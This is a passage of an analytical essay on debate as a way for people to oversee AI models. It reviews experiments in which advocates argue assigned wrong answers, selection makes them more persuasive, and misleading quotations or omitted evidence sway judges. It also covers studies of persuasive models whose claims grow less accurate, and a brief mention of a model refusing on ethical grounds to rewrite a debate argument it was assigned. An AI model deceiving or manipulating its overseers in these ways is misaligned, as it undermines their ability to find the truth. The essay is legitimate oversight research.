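| No help | 48% | 40% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 65% |
| Debate | 76% | 82.5% |
| Judge reads the story | 92.5% | 85% |

The drop in consultancy accuracy from 65% to 54% fits the downward slope. The debate figures go against the upward slope, but Fleming's figure has a standard error of about six points, so we can't tell whether single-draft debaters really did better. The difference in consultancy is also less than two standard errors. The larger set of advocates that Khan and colleagues tested gives stronger evidence for both slopes.

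### How much of the consultancy result is arithmetic

Some of the fall in consultancy accuracy follows from how accuracy and win rate are defined. If c is again the share of right answers that the judge accepts, the judge's accuracy is c + 1/2 minus the consultant's win rate. Since c cannot exceed 1, accuracy is at most 1.5 minus the win rate. The judge's accuracy is therefore at most 70% when the consultant wins 80% of the time, and at most 60% when the consultant wins 90% of the time.

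When Khan and colleagues fitted their lines, they added a data point at the end of this range, with a 100% win rate and 50% accuracy, to those for the measured consultants. The point is correct by definition, but nobody measured it, and it pulls the fitted line towards the expected result.

The experiment could still have come out differently, because a consultant that won more often only by arguing better for right answers would also have made the judge more accurate. But the consultants Khan and colleagues tested had little room to improve in that way.

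The downward slope also depends on assigning the consultant the wrong answer half the time, as if it had no preference for the truth. *AI Debate Aids Assessment* (2025) compared debate and consultancy with human judges. Its consultants on climate questions argued for the answer they preferred, which was correct 92.5% of the time. If a consultant were right that often and the judge accepted right and wrong answers at the rates in Fleming's rerun, 97.5% and 67.5%, the judge's accuracy would be about 92.6%. If selection raised those rates to 100% and 90%, accuracy would rise to about 93.3%. With half the answers wrong, the same change would cut accuracy from 65% to 55%.

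### Does honesty training explain it?

Khan and colleagues suggest why wrong consultants gained more than correct ones. The models' RLHF training tends to make them honest, so they already argue well for right answers and poorly for wrong ones. Choosing among many drafts might then help wrong consultants more, because it lets them explore deceptive approaches.

Advocates defending wrong answers sometimes conceded even against instructions, which is some evidence for this. Selection would quickly remove most of these concessions. If one draft in ten conceded and the drafts were independent, all four drafts in a best-of-4 sample would concede only once in 10,000 cases, and otherwise the scorer would normally pick one that did not. But Khan and colleagues worked hard on their prompts to prevent concessions, and the only figures they mention are changes affecting 2–3% of questions after small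 prompt edits. Concessions on that scale could explain only a small part of a large gain. Weaker forms of reluctance, such as half-hearted arguments, might explain more, but they are harder to count.

A simpler explanation is that consultants arguing for the right answer had almost no room to improve. In Fleming's rerun, a single-draft consultant already convinced the judge of 97.5% of right answers, leaving 2.5 points to gain, and 67.5% of wrong answers, leaving 32.5. Any method that made this consultant more persuasive would have to gain mostly on wrong answers, however the model was trained. Its success on about two-thirds of wrong answers also makes it doubtful that the model was poor at defending falsehoods, though it was worse at that than at defending the truth.

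Both explanations could be partly right. Comparing the gains in log-odds instead of percentage points would help separate them, because log-odds have no upper limit. If wrong consultants also gained more in log-odds, the ceiling could not fully explain their larger gains. Another test would use a model trained to follow instructions but given no honesty training. Every advocate in the experiment had gone through RLHF or similar training, so the results cannot show what honesty training contributed.

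### Why debate improved

Honesty training would have held back debaters arguing for the wrong answer as well as consultants doing so. If selection had mainly released the ability this training suppressed, the wrong side should have gained more in debate too, and debate accuracy should have fallen, but it rose. Honesty training alone therefore cannot explain both the debate and consultancy results.

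A ceiling can produce this pattern, as in the toy example with spreads of 0.8 and 0.6, as long as the right side gains at least as much as the wrong side on the log-odds scale. Extra persuasiveness that a consultant arguing for the right answer no longer needs still helps a debater against an opponent.

One of the paper's findings seems to contradict this condition. Khan and colleagues found that, among the sixteen drafts written for each argument, the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring drafts was larger for the wrong side. They suggest that a debater on the wrong side has many poor arguments available and that best-of-N discards the unpersuasive ones. The side whose drafts vary more should gain more from selection, so from this finding alone, we would expect debate accuracy to fall.

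One possible answer is that the probabilities Khan and colleagues compared are misleading because they bunch together near 100%. The two drafts about Ildwar Gorb differ by less than five percentage points, but by about 5.8 in log-odds, if all the remaining probability went to the other answer. Drafts at 20% and 80% are 60 points apart, but differ by only 2.8 in log-odds. If right-side drafts mostly score near 100%, their probabilities could look almost uniform even though they vary more in log-odds, the scale that matters. However, GPT-4-Turbo is overconfident as a judge, so the difference between 95.4% and 99.98% may not mean much.

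The placeholder offers a different answer. A misleading quotation may score very well against an opponent that offers no evidence, then lose much of its force when the real opponent quotes a passage that contradicts it. The spread of the wrong side's scores would then overstate how much selection helped that side in a real debate. A decisive quotation for the right answer should keep more of its force.

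The scores from later rounds give this some support. As the transcript filled with real arguments from both sides, GPT-4-Turbo gave lower probabilities to the wrong side's drafts and higher ones to the right side's. But when Khan and colleagues varied the length of the debate from one round to six, extra rounds did not improve accuracy. Model judges did best after one or two rounds, and GPT-3.5-Turbo did clearly worse after the second. Khan and colleagues suggest that the wrong debater becomes more persuasive as rounds continue, which is hard to reconcile with the scores.

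Debaters write their opening arguments without seeing each other's, so a one-round debate contains no rebuttals. If one round works about as well as three, most of the benefit for model judges must come from reading both sides' evidence together. Seeing both sides' evidence would then be enough to expose a misleading quotation that had scored well against the placeholder. Rescoring the same drafts against the opponent's actual opening argument would show whether this happened.

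### From persuasive advocates to future models

Khan and colleagues call the rising debate slope "weak evidence" for the claim by Irving and colleagues that debate produces truthful information when both sides play optimally. They also suggest that judges could be more accurate with even stronger debaters, and that training models to win debates may make the outcomes more truthful. In the introduction they go further and describe their results as evidence, in one domain, that debate allows oversight to continue as models become more capable.

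This last step treats a higher Elo rating as a stand-in for greater capability. That is partly reasonable because the base model was the best predictor of a debater's rating in the tournament, and GPT-4-Turbo was both the most capable model and the most persuasive. But it also means the trend mixes the effect of a better base model with the effect of inference-time selection. When Khan and colleagues kept only the best-of-N versions of Claude 2.1 and GPT-4-Turbo, debate accuracy still rose with win rate and consultancy accuracy still fell, so the weakest models did not create the trends. This comparison still combines two base models, though, and GPT-4-Turbo could account for much of the rise in debate accuracy because it understands the stories better.

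Selection also worked better when the same model scored the drafts and judged the debates. In the main experiment, GPT-4-Turbo did both. When Khan and colleagues scored the drafts with the base version of GPT-4, without its later training, accuracy was lower and rose less clearly with debater skill. This suggests that part of the gain came from matching one judge's preferences. The results with Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo as judges show that this does not explain the whole gain, because the arguments were not selected to match those models' preferences.

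The most important limitation for this inference, among those Khan and colleagues list, is that their advocates' only advantage over the judge was information. In their early trials, stronger debaters did not help a weaker judge that had the same material. An advocate's success at finding passages in a story may not predict how it would argue about a proof that the judge cannot follow.

The models also had honesty training, and Khan and colleagues note that it is unclear whether debate would work with deceptive models. A model willing to mislead from the start might find better arguments for wrong answers than current models produce in 16 or 32 drafts, and the rising slope was measured only over that range.

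The quotation checker may have contributed most to the advantage of the right answer. In a test with GPT-4-Turbo and best-of-16 sampling, judges were less accurate in both protocols when advocates could use only arguments, because advocates for wrong answers could lie more easily. Judges were more accurate with quotations alone than with the standard mixture of quotations and arguments. Khan and colleagues point out that without the checker, a dishonest debater could invent a different story in which its answer was correct. They expect useful debates to depend on evidence that someone can verify, and suggest simulators for mathematics and experimental data for physics. They also acknowledge that a stronger model may rely on knowledge from its training that it cannot easily cite and no tool can easily check.

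## Which methods worked on QuALITY, and what they changed in the arguments

Khan and colleagues made their debaters more persuasive by using a better base model, sampling more drafts, and having the debater revise a draft after criticism. The rise in debate accuracy combines the effects of all three methods, so we can't tell from it which ones improved the arguments and which only made them more appealing to the judge. But Khan and colleagues also published win rates from every match and statistics on the arguments, which help separate the methods' effects.

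### How critique-and-refine works

Critique-and-refine gives the debater something like an editor's comments before it submits an argument. Each argument goes through five steps:

1. The debater writes one or more drafts, and a preference model picks the one most likely to persuade the judge, as in best-of-N.
2. A critic model, which can read the story, writes several criticisms of that draft.
3. A second preference model answers yes or no to whether each criticism would help the debater. The criticism with the highest probability of a yes goes to the debater.
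4. The debater writes as many new versions as there were drafts in step 1.
5. The first preference model picks the most persuasive new version, and the debater submits it.

With a single criticism, this amounts to one round of Self-Refine, an earlier method in which a model gives feedback on its own output and then rewrites it.

To improve the substance of the arguments, Khan and colleagues told the critic that its most important job was to find better quotations in the story. They also told it to point out quotations that the debater had repeated, copied inaccurately or chosen so badly that they helped the opponent.

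Rewriting also caused problems. When the critic could make five points, debaters tried to act on all of them and overran the word limit, so Khan and colleagues limited the critic to two points and 150 words. Debaters also conceded more often, because those defending the wrong answer could not rebut some criticisms. The team therefore restated the assigned answer in the rewriting prompt, told the debater not to concede and let it ignore advice that would weaken its case. Some rewrites mentioned the critique, which the judge was not supposed to know about. Debaters with the wrong answer did this more often, which could have given the answer away, so the team rejected rewrites that contained the word "critique". Claude 2.1 occasionally refused on ethical grounds to rewrite an argument, in which case the debater submitted the original.

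The algorithm also has two weaknesses that better prompts would not fix. The model that chooses among the criticisms does not see the story, so it cannot check whether a recommended quotation is genuine or whether a better one exists. Khan and colleagues mention that critics sometimes misquoted the story. The algorithm also picks the final argument only from the rewrites, so the debater loses the original draft even if it was better than all of them.

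### Best-of-N against critique-and-refine at equal cost

Khan and colleagues counted calls to the debater's model to compare the methods fairly. Four drafts, eight criticisms and four rewrites take 16 calls, the same as best-of-16. With the same number of calls, best-of-N produced more persuasive debaters than criticism and rewriting did.

The budgets were probably not quite equal. Khan and colleagues generated three candidates for every draft they needed, to enforce the word limits, so best-of-16 required 48 candidate arguments. If the rewrites went through the same filter, the combined method required 24 arguments and eight criticisms. But extra computation does not explain the result, because GPT-4-Turbo choosing the best of eight drafts, on half the nominal computing budget, won 57% of the time against GPT-4-Turbo with four drafts and eight criticisms.

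Used alone, critique-and-refine barely helped GPT-4-Turbo. With sixteen criticisms and one rewrite, the model won 50.4% of the time against a version of itself that wrote a single draft. Claude 2.1 gained more, winning 54% of the time with only two criticisms. Each win rate has a standard error of about two points. Khan and colleagues suggest that writing a useful criticism is harder than recognising a good argument.

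Another method was to add transcripts of past debates to the prompt, with the winner marked. Eight transcripts helped Claude 2.1 slightly, but it did worse with 32 than with none, and best-of-8 beat both. Letting the debater plan in a hidden scratchpad helped both Claude 2.1 and GPT-4-Turbo, so every debater in the main tournament had one.

### How much the base model mattered

The base model was the best predictor of a debater's rating, and GPT-3.5-Turbo is the clearest example. Its best-of-sixteen version beat its single-draft version 77% of the time, a lead of about 214 Elo points. But with GPT-4-Turbo as judge, the best-of-sixteen version still lost 58% of the time to a single draft from Claude 2.1, and all five versions of GPT-3.5-Turbo finished at the bottom of the ranking.

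Sampling more drafts was enough to close the gap between Claude 2.1 and GPT-4-Turbo. GPT-4-Turbo beat Claude 2.1 58% of the time when each wrote a single draft. Claude 2.1 choosing the best of four drafts beat single-draft Claude 2.1 60% of the time, so three extra drafts helped about as much as switching to the better model. Claude 2.1 with sixteen drafts finished fourth, one place above GPT-4-Turbo with four drafts, although the two were never matched against each other. Khan and colleagues had expected every version of GPT-4-Turbo to beat every version of Claude 2.1.

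Khan and colleagues report that more drafts stopped helping GPT-4-Turbo at about sixteen, but the plateau may begin earlier, since best-of-16 had only a 50.4% win rate against best-of-8. Best-of-32 did no better. They sampled its drafts at a higher temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random, and they suspect that this made the drafts too varied. Some flattening was likely at any temperature, because if scores follow a bell curve, going from 16 drafts to 32 raises the average best score by only about 0.3 standard deviations.

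### Quotations

Stronger debaters used more quotations that passed the checker, even within a single model family. Both best-of-N and critique-and-refine increased the number of these quotations. Claude 2.1 quoted most often but used shorter passages. GPT-4-Turbo had the smallest share of quotations that failed the check, and Khan and colleagues consider this a likely reason for its higher rating.

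One wrong word can make a quotation fail the check, so the researchers also counted invented quotations, meaning those of more than seven words that resembled nothing in the story. Weaker debaters invented more quotations and repeated the same quotation more often.

These figures are good evidence that the arguments gained substance, because a debater can only produce a long, accurate and relevant quotation by finding it in the story. But the judge was instructed to trust only verified quotations, and the debaters were told that verified quotations were crucial, so selection would have favoured such quotations even when they proved little.

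The checker confirms that the quoted words appear in the story, but not who says them or what they mean. In one debate, the question was what a man called Paul was doing in Tangier. In the story, Paul and the narrator are both visitors from other planets. Paul explains that he is looking for meat, and the narrator explains that he is scouting for tourists who enjoy watching wars. The debater with the wrong answer quoted the narrator's explanation and attributed it to Paul, and the checker marked the quotation as verified. The other debater objected but kept repeating Paul's own explanation, which the story doesn't explicitly attribute to him. In the next line of the story, Paul frowns and complains that wars could spoil good meat. Quoting that line would have settled the matter, but neither debater did. The human judge leaned towards the wrong answer, with 55% confidence, partly because the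 quotation was verified.

### Quotations without arguments

In the test that removed either the quotations or the arguments, the model judge was most accurate with quotations alone, so adding prose to the quotations helped the wrong side more than the right one. Khan and colleagues kept both in their main experiments because the combination is easier for people to read and closer to how people use language models.

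This is the clearest sign that some of the persuasiveness in these debates worked against the truth. A more capable model would write better prose as well as find better quotations, and on QuALITY the prose favoured the wrong side. But all the advocates in this test used best-of-16, so it does not show whether selection made the prose more misleading. Repeating it with single-draft advocates would test that.

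Optimising for longer may favour misleading tactics. Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (*Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, 2025) kept the model fixed and evolved the prompts that told it how to argue. They began with 35 prompts in seven families, including rationality, authority and emotional appeal, and ran tournaments on QuALITY questions. After each tournament they dropped the weaker half of each family and had a language model write variations on the rest. Each generation builds on the prompts that survived the last, so this method can find tactics that best-of-N would almost never sample.

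In a run with a 7-billion-parameter model, rational prompts gained most at first, but deceptive prompts overtook them in the last two of twenty generations. This need not lower judge accuracy, since a debater with the right answer can also use a deceptive prompt. In a separate ten-question run with a model of the same size, Reedi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.892 between a prompt's rating and judge accuracy on new questions. However, that figure covers all seven prompt families, including one they evolved to argue badly, so the bad prompts may account for much of the correlation.

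### Length, position and unverified claims

Critique-and-refine was hard to assess at first because the judge preferred longer arguments and debaters tended to add the critic's points without cutting anything. Khan and colleagues confirmed the judge's preference in a tournament where Claude 2.1 and GPT-4-Turbo aimed for 100, 200 or 300 words per argument.

Claude 2.1 sometimes wrote 70 words more than requested, so Khan and colleagues asked debaters for 100 words and rejected drafts under 70 or over 150. If too few drafts passed, they used rejected ones and cut off any that were too long. These limits reduce the advantage of padding but do not remove it, since a 150-word argument is still more than twice as long as a 70-word one. Debaters that used critique-and-refine wrote more words within the limits, so any remaining preference for length should have helped them, but best-of-N still beat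 them.

GPT-3.5-Turbo had the strongest preference for answers in a particular position, but GPT-4-Turbo also reversed some verdicts when the answers changed places. Khan and colleagues found that it reversed its verdict with more than 98% confidence in a quarter of all cases. They kept letters and names out of the debaters' prompts so that a program could swap the two sides for the judge's second reading without running a new debate.

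Averaging the two readings removes the bias but also shrinks the measured differences between debaters, because a judge that always picks the first answer gives both sides a 50% win rate. If position alone decides 30% of verdicts and the better debater wins 70% of the rest, its measured win rate is 64%. This may partly explain why weaker judges gave the debaters more similar ratings.

To check that the judge's rewritten instructions made it heed the quotation labels, Khan and colleagues relabelled one side's verified quotations as unverified in transcripts for 150 questions. Accuracy was high when the relabelled quotations belonged to the side defending the wrong answer and low when they belonged to the side defending the right one. The judge had learned to heed the labels, which protects it against invented quotations but not against genuine ones used misleadingly, as in the debate about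 Paul. More recent models vary widely in how much they check. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, judges checked the claims behind at least 91% of their correct verdicts in full debates for three pairings of advocate and judge, but only 31% and 53% for the other two.

This kind of polish can sway people too. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) generated debates about four detective stories with known culprits, then rewrote one side's arguments to be wordier, use more jargon, contain logical fallacies or exploit first impressions. Each of 369 people judged one debate. On average, the changes moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side, whichever suspect it accused.

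Wordiness had the largest estimated effect, at 11.1 points, but this fell just short of statistical significance. The wordier side also received an extra supporting reason, so its arguments differed in content as well as length. Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. But Liu and colleagues kept the same speaking order throughout each story, with the real culprit's accuser first in two stories and second in the other two, so some of the difference may come from the stories themselves.

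### When the scorer and the judge differ

In Khan and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4-Turbo both scored the drafts and judged the debates, so selection may have exploited quirks of that model. Accuracy also rose with the debaters' ratings when other models judged, which seems to count against that possibility. But accuracy was lower and rose less clearly when GPT-4-Base, the base version of GPT-4, scored the drafts, which seems to support it.

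The win rates from the tournament help reconcile these results. The table averages them over three groups of matches. In each group, all three judges read the same transcripts, and only GPT-4-Turbo had helped select the arguments.

| Average win rate | GPT-4-Turbo judging | Claude 2.1 judging | GPT-3.5-Turbo judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo against Claude 2.1, same number of drafts (2 matches) | 56% | 59% | 56% |
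| More drafts against fewer, same model (13 matches) | 57% | 56% | 54% |
| Best-of-N against critique-and-refine, same model (9 matches) | 58% | 55% | 51% |

The better base model's advantage was as large with the other judges as with GPT-4-Turbo, although this is based on only two matches. The advantage from extra drafts shrank slightly with the other judges, most of all with GPT-3.5-Turbo, which also distinguished less between debaters in general. So most of the persuasiveness gained by selecting among drafts carried over to judges that the selection had not targeted.

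Best-of-N's advantage over critique-and-refine almost disappeared with GPT-3.5-Turbo as judge. The nine matches did not use equal compute, but that cannot explain the difference between judges, because the same transcripts produced 58% with one judge and 51% with another. Part of best-of-N's lead probably comes from being scored by the model that later judged the debate. Khan and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from the rankings, where the other two judges placed GPT-4-Turbo's critique-and-refine versions higher and Claude 2.1's best-of-N versions lower than GPT-4-Turbo did.

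Better base models could produce much of the rising trend for all three judges, so the trend is weaker evidence about selection than it appears.

The test with GPT-4-Base has its own problem. Khan and colleagues did not run a new tournament for it, but plotted the new accuracies against the old ratings, which were based on arguments that GPT-4-Turbo had selected. If GPT-4-Base chose less persuasive arguments, some of those ratings were no longer accurate, and that alone would make the trend look weaker.

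GPT-4-Base may also have been a poor scorer. It preferred the first answer so strongly that Khan and colleagues could not use it to measure a judge's confidence. A constant preference would not change the ranking of one debater's drafts, since they all appear in the same position, but it suggests that the arguments had less effect on the model's choices. Khan and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy to the two models' different preferences, but the test cannot distinguish this explanation from worse judgement by GPT-4-Base. Scoring the drafts with Claude 2.1, which was a reasonably good judge in the tournament, would have been a fairer test.

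## Whether arguments chosen to persuade a model also persuade people

The judges in the QuALITY tournament were all language models, and GPT-4-Turbo chose the arguments they read. People may find different arguments convincing, and oversight ultimately depends on people. Khan and colleagues therefore gave human judges debates and consultancies in which GPT-4-Turbo wrote the arguments and picked the best of sixteen drafts.

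### Human judges on the QuALITY stories

They recruited and trained 30 people, then kept the 21 who agreed most with the others and explained their verdicts best, without using the answer key to choose them. After five weeks of practice batches, these judges gave 953 verdicts on the 47 questions of the main test.

| Judge's situation | Human judges | GPT-4-Turbo as judge |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 60% | 48% |
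| Consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |

The unaided figure for people comes from a separate batch of 24 questions, so gains over it are approximate. In the dataset's original tests, people who could read the story answered 89% of the hard questions correctly. They would probably score higher on the clearer questions that Khan and colleagues selected, but debate still brought judges who had never seen the story close to the accuracy of people who could read it.

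Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy, both when they only read a finished transcript and when they could question the advocates between rounds, although the second difference only just reached statistical significance. Questioning the advocates did not make debate judges more accurate.

People did better than GPT-4-Turbo in every row, but their lead was 24 points in consultancy, twice their lead in debate. A judge's accuracy in consultancy cannot exceed 1.5 minus the consultant's win rate, so these consultants convinced people at most about 72% of the time, compared with a limit of 96% for GPT-4-Turbo. Some of the persuasiveness that selection added may therefore have worked only on the model that did the selecting. People may also be more suspicious of a lone advocate. Researchers could separate these explanations by showing single-draft consultants to both kinds of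 judge on the same questions.

People also had a better sense than GPT-4-Turbo of when they might be wrong. They gave each verdict with a confidence between 5% and 95%, and in debate they tended to be underconfident, while GPT-4-Turbo was overconfident. In the debates without questioning, Khan and colleagues discarded verdicts given with less than 75% confidence, which left 65% of the verdicts and raised accuracy to 94%. Pooling several people's verdicts on a question, weighted by confidence, raised debate accuracy to between 95% and 98%.

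### Weaker debaters in front of people

The practice batches give some idea of whether selection helped human judges, because the team changed the advocates between batches. The first batch used a version of GPT-4 that wrote a single draft. Later batches used GPT-4-Turbo with either the best of four drafts or eight criticisms and a rewrite. The judges' accuracy in debate stayed between 86% and 92% from the first batch through the main test, which used the best of 16 drafts.

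These results show no sign that selection improved human verdicts, but they aren't much evidence against it either. Each batch used new questions, because nobody can judge the same story twice, and the prompts and word limits changed too. Accuracy also started so high that selection had little room to improve it.

Khan and colleagues also tested weaker debaters on another batch of 32 questions. They used Claude 2.1 with the best of four drafts (tournament rating 79) and GPT-3.5-Turbo with the best of sixteen (−60). GPT-4-Turbo with the best of sixteen was rated 141. With both weaker models, human judges were less accurate in debate than in any batch with GPT-4 models. The weaker consultants were also less persuasive. Human judges, too, were therefore more accurate when debaters were stronger, at least when that strength came mainly from a better base model.

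The Elo ratings predicted the size of these differences badly. They imply that GPT-4-Turbo's version should beat Claude 2.1's about 59% of the time, and Claude 2.1's should beat GPT-3.5-Turbo's about 69%. The larger gap is between the two weaker models, yet people's results with those two were almost the same. Khan and colleagues conclude that people and language models probably differ in what persuades them.

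The debate results alone would not establish this, because two debaters can help a judge equally when each argues against a copy of itself, even if one would usually beat the other. But the consultancy results were also similar, and they measure persuasiveness directly. The judge's accuracy when the consultant is right, minus the judge's accuracy when the consultant is wrong, equals twice the consultant's win rate minus one. If the 519 verdicts were split evenly between two models and two protocols, each figure would be based on about 130 verdicts, so a difference of a few percentage points could have gone unnoticed.

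GPT-3.5-Turbo depended on selection far more than Claude 2.1 did, yet it caught up with Claude 2.1 when people judged the arguments. If the arguments GPT-4-Turbo chose had appealed only to models, GPT-3.5-Turbo should have done worse with people than its rating implied. Selection may have made its arguments more persuasive to people too, or whatever made Claude 2.1 better may have influenced people less than it influenced GPT-4-Turbo.

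### Why people chose wrong answers

The human judges gave 161 wrong verdicts in the main test, in 12% of debates and 22% of consultancies. Khan and colleagues read all of these transcripts and labelled each with every error that contributed to the wrong verdict.

In 67% of the wrongly judged debates, the debater with the right answer chose its evidence poorly. Often the story contained a line that would have settled the question, but the debater never quoted it, or spent a later round repeating an earlier quotation. In 26% of these debates, that debater did not properly answer its opponent, and in 25% the judge misread something or missed a key piece of evidence. In 74% of the wrongly judged consultancies, the judge could not get the consultant, who was defending the wrong answer, to reveal the key evidence. Judges accepted an implausible case too readily in only 14% of them.

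Michael and colleagues had found much the same with human advocates. Debaters would help people more if they found better quotations, and selecting among drafts can supply these if at least one draft contains the decisive line. But selection can also help a consultant hide evidence. When GPT-4-Turbo scored the two drafts about Ildwar Gorb, it gave the lower score to the one with an inconvenient admission. A consultant that repeatedly submits the higher-scoring draft will tend to leave such lines out, and people had the most trouble with omitted lines.

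People and models probably responded to much the same thing in these debates. In a survey partway through the practice batches, 81% of the judges who replied said they relied mostly on quotations. Relying on quotations is safer here than elsewhere because of the quotation checker.

### Selection against a model of human persuasion

GPT-4-Turbo chose the QuALITY drafts by predicting a verdict, with no data on how people judge. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test of a scorer trained on people's reactions in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. They recruited 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom to discuss political issues with one of 19 language models. Each model tried to persuade its partner of an assigned position over two to ten turns. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after, and the researchers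 compared the final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

The scorer was a version of GPT-4o trained on 56,283 of these conversations to predict how much a participant's opinion would change, given the conversation so far. At every turn, the persuading model wrote 12 candidate replies, or 20 in the last of the three studies, and sent the one with the largest predicted change. This is best-of-N with a preference model trained on data from people.

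Selection worked well on open models that had received only basic training in conversation. Across an 8-billion-parameter and a 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, it added 2.32 percentage points to the shift in opinion. The smaller model's effect rose from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which took an estimated fifty times as much computation to train.

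Selection added only 0.63 points on average on commercial models such as GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, and nothing in one of the two studies that used it. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models give more consistent replies, so the scorer had less variation to select from. This fits the rule that the gain from selection is proportional to the spread of the scores. They also note that all the candidates for a reply came from the same prompt, so using different prompts might have produced more varied candidates.

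They estimated the effect of scale by comparing models trained with different amounts of computation. Each tenfold increase added 1.59 points across all models and 1.83 points across those with identical conversational training. At the second rate, choosing among a dozen replies, which added 2.32 points, improved this one measure as much as a roughly twentyfold increase in training computation, while using far less computation.

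Selection was also a poor substitute for a larger model in its effect on accuracy. The researchers used GPT-4o to extract the factual claims from the conversations and a version with web search to rate their accuracy, and the ratings agreed well with those of two professional fact-checkers. Among the models with identical conversational training, larger models made more accurate claims, but selection lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 percentage points. An experimenter who used selection to imitate a larger model would therefore have matched its persuasiveness but not its accuracy.

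A two-point loss of accuracy is small, and other changes reduce accuracy far more. Of two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in OpenAI's post-training, the later one was 3.50 points more persuasive, but its share of accurate claims was 12.53 points lower. So a developer's own improvements can also make a model more persuasive and less accurate, and future models may not follow the pattern of the larger Llama models.

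Falsehood itself does not seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told the 405-billion-parameter model to invent information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Participants moved further when models made more factual claims of any kind. Across different prompts, each extra claim went with about 0.30 points more movement. Selection led the open models to make only 1.15 more claims per conversation, which at that rate would explain about a third of a point of the 2.32-point effect. The rest must have come from something other than the number of claims, and the experiment does not show what.

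### How much of the effect is volume

In a later experiment, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*) compared newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with skilled human persuaders. They told the models to argue with facts and did not select among their replies. The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, who were paid for about eight hours of research and earned bonuses for doing well. The AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than these debaters and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. In a separate experiment, it raised donations to Save the Children by 21.3 pence per person out of a £1 bonus, compared with 6.6 pence for the canvassers.

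The AI wrote an average of 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. The researchers therefore limited an AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed. Its advantage over debaters who had since practised against the AI fell from 4.1 points to zero, and the number of factual claims it made fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants' suspicions that a partner was making things up were almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were false.

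This affects how to read the QuALITY results. The unrestricted AI wrote about 1,900 words per conversation, at 294 words a reply. A QuALITY debater has 450 words in total, which is much closer to what the restricted AI wrote. This limit prevents debaters from writing at length, an ability that may make newer models more persuasive with people. The limit suits an experiment on the quality of arguments, but an overseer who reads unlimited text from a future system would face a different kind of advocate.

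In a follow-up survey in September 2026, five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This fading does little to protect an overseer, because the overseer's verdict takes effect as soon as it is given.

### What political persuasion leaves out

The participants in these political experiments gave opinions on policy, so there was no right answer and the researchers could not measure judge accuracy. Unlike judges in oversight, the participants had no reason to search for the truth, and no program checked quotations for them. The most important difference is that no opponent argued the other side, which makes consultancy the closest oversight protocol.

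The results are therefore good evidence that selection by a trained model can make an advocate more persuasive to people while making its claims slightly less accurate. They don't show whether an opponent would have caught the false claims. An opponent with 150 words would find it hard to answer an advocate that makes 37 claims in one conversation, but debate rules could limit the number of claims.

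### When model judges and people diverge

Carro and colleagues compared people and models as judges of debates that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote about ten little-known developments, such as supersonic aircraft. Judges first picked one of two statements about a development, then read the debate and chose again. The experimenters balanced the groups so that about half the judges started with a false general belief, for example that supersonic aircraft had never existed.

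Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among the 92 people who judged alone, of whom 38 were right before reading the debate and 53 after. People in two other groups also became more accurate after reading the debate, going from 52.0% to 63.0% in the group that later discussed it with other people and from 50.5% to 54.3% in the group that later discussed it with two language models. Neither of these gains was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The people judging alone started well below the other groups, so their gain probably overstates what debate usually adds. Among people who read a consultancy, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%.

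Model judges mostly did not improve. GPT-5.2 did, but GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro changed little, and Gemini 3 Flash's small gain was not significant. All three small open models did worse after reading the debates. The 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

Carro and colleagues think the facts were probably in the larger models' training data. Those judges started between 85% and 93%, so they had little room to improve, and they still finished far ahead of the people. The small models also started above the people, but they may have been too weak to evaluate Claude Opus 4.5's arguments. Debate may help most when the judge lacks information but can follow the reasoning, as human judges presumably could.

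The experimenters also had the models judge every debate under two sets of instructions, one to hold a correct view of the general topic and one to hold a mistaken view. Averaged over both, the larger models' starting accuracy was a little over 50%, closer to the people's. After the debates, the averages for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro rose significantly, to about 60%. Claude Sonnet 4's average did not improve, and when it started from the mistaken view, its accuracy fell from 13.1% to 8.1%. These results are hard to interpret because the instructions told the model to keep its assigned view but also to give it up for strong enough reasons, so a model that stays wrong may only be following the first instruction.

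A model judge is therefore most useful as a stand-in for human judges when it cannot already know the answer and is capable enough to follow the arguments. Experiments on QuALITY with GPT-4-Turbo as judge met both conditions, and debate beat consultancy with both human and model judges. The strongest debater also ranked first with both, but the model's ratings exaggerated the difference between the two weaker debaters. When questions concern well-known facts, results from a model judge can get even the direction of the effect wrong. In the study by Carro and colleagues, an experimenter who had used only Claude Sonnet 4 as a judge would have concluded that debate does not help.

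Model judges are still the only practical way to score thousands of drafts, so experimenters will keep using them to select arguments. We need a more controlled test of whether that selection helps people find the truth, because in the QuALITY trials with people, the base model, the questions or both changed whenever the amount of selection changed. Separate groups of people could judge the same questions, with each group seeing GPT-4-Turbo debaters that submit either one draft, the best of four or the best of sixteen.

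## Using stronger base models instead of more samples

A stronger base model changes what an advocate knows and how well it reasons, so using one is the closest experimenters can come to testing a more capable system. The base model mattered most on QuALITY, where the judge could not read the story, so a stronger model may have helped mostly by finding better passages. When the judge has the same material as the advocates, a stronger model has to help the judge reason, and most experiments of this kind have found little or no benefit.

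### Early trials with nothing hidden

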